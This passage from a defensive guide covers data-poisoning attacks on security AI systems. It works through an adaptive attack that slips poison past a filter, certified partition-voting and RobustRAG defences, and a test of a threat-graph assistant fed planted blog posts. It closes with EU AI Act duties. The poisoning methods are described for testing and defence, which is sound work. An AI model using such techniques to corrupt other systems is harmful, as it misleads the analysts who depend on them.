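7. Raise the budget until the attack succeeds. If it still fails when almost everything the system reads is poison, look for a bug in the test.
8. If the team changes the defence, start again with new targets.

For step 4, the two-level optimisation problem needs only one change. If the defender runs a filter *F* before training, the inner problem becomes

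θ\*(*P*) = arg min over θ of Loss(θ; *F*(*D* ∪ *P*)),

so the attacker gains nothing from poison that the filter deletes.

In the toy relevance classifier, the irrelevant examples have 1, 2 and 3 security terms and the relevant ones have 6, 7 and 8. Suppose the defender adds a filter that deletes any example labelled "irrelevant" with more than 5 terms. This stops the original attack, which added pages with 8 terms labelled "irrelevant". But an attacker who knows the rule can add two pages with 5 terms, also labelled "irrelevant". This raises the irrelevant average to 16/5 = 3.2 and the threshold to 5.1, so the classifier discards a real report with 5 terms.

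Reports with 6 terms are safe from this attack at any budget. Every irrelevant example that survives the filter has at most 5 terms, so their average stays below 5 and the threshold below (5 + 7)/2 = 6. This guarantee covers only poison labelled "irrelevant". If the attacker adds a single page of 100 terms labelled "relevant", the relevant average rises to 30.25 and the threshold to about 16, and the classifier discards every real report in the example.

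### Guarantees from partition voting

A robustness certificate is a guarantee of this kind for a real model. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain one by training many models on separate parts of the data:

1. Compute a hash of each training sample and use it to assign the sample to one of, say, 100 groups.
2. Train one model on each group.
3. Let every model vote on each new input, and return the answer with the most votes.

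An inserted sample goes into one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 70 models call a file malicious and 30 call it benign. Each changed vote narrows the gap by two. After 19 changes the vote is 51 to 49, and after 20 it is a 50–50 tie. In general, the number of changed votes that an answer is sure to survive is

(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − *t*)/2, rounded down,

where *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if the winner would. For 70 to 30, that is 19 or 20. An attacker who alters an existing sample can change two votes, because the altered sample may move to another group. A guarantee against 19 insertions therefore covers only 9 alterations.

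The team doesn't need a clean copy of the data to use this, because it can count the votes of models trained on the samples it received. If an attacker inserted no more than 19 of those samples, models trained without them would have given the same answer. This requires repeatable training, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples and fix the random seeds.

The guarantee can also cover backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that the trigger must not fool models trained on clean data. If malware with the trigger already evades those models, the vote will preserve the wrong answer.

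#### The cost in accuracy

Each model sees only a small part of the data, so it learns less. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three image datasets. The last column shows how many training images can be inserted or deleted with half of the test images still guaranteed a correct answer.

| Training data | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Guaranteed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
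| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

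Digits are easy to recognise from a few examples, so a vote among thousands of small models is still accurate. On the photographs, using more models lowered both the accuracy and the guarantee, because weak models disagree more. With 1,000 models, fewer than half the answers were right even without an attack.

A second version of the method protects only against flipped labels, but it loses much less accuracy. Every model learns from all the images, and only the labels are split among the models. With 1,000 models, accuracy on the photographs was 89%, and predictions for half the test images withstood 392 flipped labels. But this version assumes that the samples are trustworthy. Malware files and threat reports come from outsiders, so it wouldn't stop the clean-label attacks on malware detectors.

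The known malware attacks use far too much poison for the main version to withstand. With *k* models, the guarantee covers at most *k*/2 changes, and only if all the models agree. If a share *s* of *N* training samples is poison, the team needs at least 2*sN* models, and each one gets 1/(2*s*) samples on average. At 1% poison, that is 50 files per model, however large the dataset is. To withstand the 6,000 poisoned files in the study by Severi and colleagues, a team would need 12,000 models with 50 files each. At the 0.1% used for Jigsaw Puzzle, each model would get 500 apps.

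Better voting schemes may improve these figures somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes one that splits the data more finely and reuses each part in several models. A large improvement may be impossible, though. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture holds and both methods use the learning algorithm that needs the least data, they are within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

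### Why few threat graphs have a guarantee

Partition voting works when each planted item reaches only one model, which is hard to arrange in a graph. If a team splits the nodes into groups but keeps the links between groups, a planted node could influence several models. Many certificates for graph neural networks cover only changes made to the graph after training, so they don't apply to poisoned training data.

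Assigning each fact to a single group would confine a false fact to one model, but it would leave each model with very little to learn from. If a team split Xi and colleagues' cyber-threat graph among 100 models, each would get about 9,960 facts, covering at most 19,920 entities, or 11% of the total. Questions that need two linked facts would be even harder to answer, because both facts would be in the same group only 1% of the time. Guo's voting scheme avoids this by giving each model most of the facts, but then a false fact also reaches most of the models.

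#### Separating the retrieved passages

RobustRAG, a defence by Xiang and colleagues for language models that answer from retrieved text, separates the passages instead of the training data. The model answers the question once from each passage. The software then extracts keywords from the answers and discards those that appear in only a few. Finally, the model answers the question from the remaining keywords, without the passages.

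By default, a keyword must appear in at least 20% of the answers, or in three answers if that is fewer. Suppose a system retrieves ten passages about BrickerBot, one of them planted, and each leads to an answer, so the cut-off is two. If only the planted passage recommends a credential reset, the software discards that remedy. But if an honest passage also mentions it, perhaps while comparing BrickerBot with Mirai, the count reaches two and the software keeps the remedy. To certify an answer, the software tries every combination of such borderline keywords and checks that the final answer is correct each time.

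Xiang and colleagues compared ordinary retrieval with the keyword method on 100 short-answer questions, using Mistral-7B, a small open model. Ordinary retrieval answered 69% correctly without an attack and 16% when one of the ten passages came from the PoisonedRAG attack. The keyword method answered 71% correctly without the attack and 72% with it. Its certified accuracy was 38%, meaning that no attacker who controls one passage in ten could push accuracy below 38% on those questions. The worst possible attack would therefore leave accuracy between 38% and 72%, and testing more attacks can only lower the upper limit.

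RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long per question as ordinary retrieval in the settings Xiang and colleagues timed. It was designed for questions that need a single passage, but many threat questions combine several facts. RobustRAG's guarantee also shrinks as the attacker controls more passages, and it reaches zero when the attacker controls five out of ten. Xiang and colleagues point out that useful honest passages have to outnumber malicious ones, but a new malware family may have only one or two honest reports. If a graph merges text from several reports into one description, as LightRAG does, a single false report can also appear in several of the items that RobustRAG treats as separate.

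Most teams will therefore have to rely on measured attack rates, with certificates for a few components at best.

### A worked decision

A team wants an AI assistant to recommend malware remedies to its analysts, based on the team's threat graph. The numbers in this example are invented.

The attacker is an outsider who knows 70% of the graph's facts and can publish 20 blog posts about a malware family. They want the assistant to recommend a credential reset for malware that a reset won't remove. In the adaptive test, the attacker also knows every rule of the defence and controls one small blog on the team's list of approved sources.

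One trial is one malware family. The testers choose 120 families for which the unpoisoned assistant never recommends a credential reset, and attack each in a fresh copy of the graph. Before the first attack, they set three limits:

- The attack succeeds in no more than 5% of trials.
- The defence lowers accuracy on 500 ordinary questions by no more than 5 percentage points, with refusals counted as wrong.
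- The defence holds back no more than 3% of 2,000 genuine reports for longer than a day.

Each limit applies to the unfavourable end of the 95% interval, so that a small sample can't pass by luck. The testers try two defences. The first admits only approved sources. The second also holds each new remedy until another, independent source confirms it. The figures in brackets are the unfavourable ends of the intervals.

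| Measure | Limit | No defence | Source filter | Filter and second source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 5% | 54 of 120 (54%) | 0 of 120 (3.0%) | 0 of 120 (3.0%) |
| Adaptive attack | 5% | Not run | 9 of 120 (13.8%) | 1 of 120 (4.6%) |
| Ordinary questions answered correctly | – | 440 of 500 | 435 of 500 | 428 of 500 |
| Loss of accuracy, in points | 5 | – | 1.0 (2.7) | 2.4 (4.5) |
| Genuine reports held over a day | 3% | 0 of 2,000 | 18 of 2,000 (1.4%) | 70 of 2,000 (4.4%) |

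The accuracy intervals are paired because both versions answered the same questions. With the source filter, 12 correct answers became wrong and 7 wrong ones became correct, a net loss of 5. With the second-source rule, 21 became wrong and 9 became correct. If *b* answers become wrong and *c* become correct out of *n*, the interval extends about 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n* on either side of the measured loss, which is 1.7 points for the source filter.

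The source filter fails because the adaptive attacker published through the approved blog and succeeded against nine families. The filter stopped the original attack every time, so a team that had run only that attack would have approved it.

The second-source rule stops nearly all of these attacks, and accuracy stays within its limit. But the rule delays too many genuine reports, many of them about threats that only one source has covered. The version with the rule therefore fails too, so neither version of the assistant is ready for use.

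The team set the limit on delayed reports at 3% because it judged longer delays to be harmful, and nothing in the test justifies raising the limit to 5% so that the system passes. A better option might be to show analysts an unconfirmed remedy immediately, clearly labelled, but keep it out of the assistant's answers. That would be a different system, so it would need its own limits and a new test, with another adaptive attack and malware families that nobody used while designing it.

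### Tests that only appear to pass

A test can produce a low attack success rate for reasons that have nothing to do with resilience. These are the most common ones:

| What went wrong | How to catch it |
|---|---|
| The attack doesn't work on any system | Run it with the defences off and check that it succeeds |
| The simulated attacker is too clumsy | Test several levels of skill, including plausible names and sources |
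| The poison takes a different route from the real one, such as pasted text instead of a tool reply | Use the interface that analysts and agents use |
| The system is still running on the old embeddings or index | Check that their hashes changed after the rebuild |
| The defended system refuses most questions | Report refusals, and count them as wrong when measuring accuracy |
| Repeated answers count as separate trials | Count questions or malware families instead |
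| The team tuned the defence on the test questions | Keep a set of questions that the designers never see |
| Average accuracy hides a targeted attack or backdoor | Score the targeted items separately |

### When to test again

A pass applies only to the version of the system tested. The hashes and version numbers frozen at the start of the test identify that version, and a change to any of them may invalidate the result.

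| Event | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| A new feed, or a new name on the approved list | Fabricated reports sent through that source, and the count of delayed genuine reports |
| Retraining of a classifier or embeddings | Targeted attacks, backdoors and clean performance |
| A new language model for extraction or answering | Every test in which that model reads or writes anything |
| A change to a prompt, tool or access right | The agent tests |
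| A change to a defence or its threshold | The original and adaptive attacks, and the cost measures |
| A newly published attack that fits the system | That attack, adapted to the team's defences |
| Suspected poisoning | The full test, after a rebuild from trusted sources |

A team can't always predict these events, because a hosted model can change while its name stays the same, as happened during He's experiment. Teams that use hosted models should therefore also retest on fixed dates.

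A full test after every small change would take too many resources, but a short one can catch large failures. If a change raises an attack's success rate to 10%, a run of 30 independent trials has a 96% chance of including at least one successful attack. If the rate rises only to 2%, the chance is about 45%. A short run with no successful attacks therefore justifies keeping the system running until the next full test, but not skipping that test.

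### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. "Where appropriate", protection must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data (data poisoning) and on pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning).

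Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs. The retraining loop that Shafee and colleagues simulated, in which a classifier learns from its own confirmed alerts, carries this kind of risk. The article's description of data poisoning, like NIST's, does not cover false facts in a graph that no model retrains on, but the article's general duty to resist outsiders who alter a system's outputs probably would.

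The article applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it serves a sensitive purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, or because it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I or a safety component of one. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), narrowed the definition of a safety component. The component must be meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or its failure must endanger them. A graph that only informs analysts would probably not meet this definition, but a system that can automatically shut down equipment in a hospital or power station might. A team therefore has to check its own use against both annexes.

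The same amendment postponed the duties. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Some systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. If they meet the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law, they count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

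Neither Article 15 nor the amendment sets a maximum attack success rate or prescribes a test. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) found shortcomings in Article 15 and called for closer links between its legal terms and machine-learning research. Technical standards should eventually supply some of the detail, and a system that follows the official ones will be presumed to comply, but the standards are late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, covering quality management. The others were still in development, so for now each team has to choose its own limits and be able to justify them.
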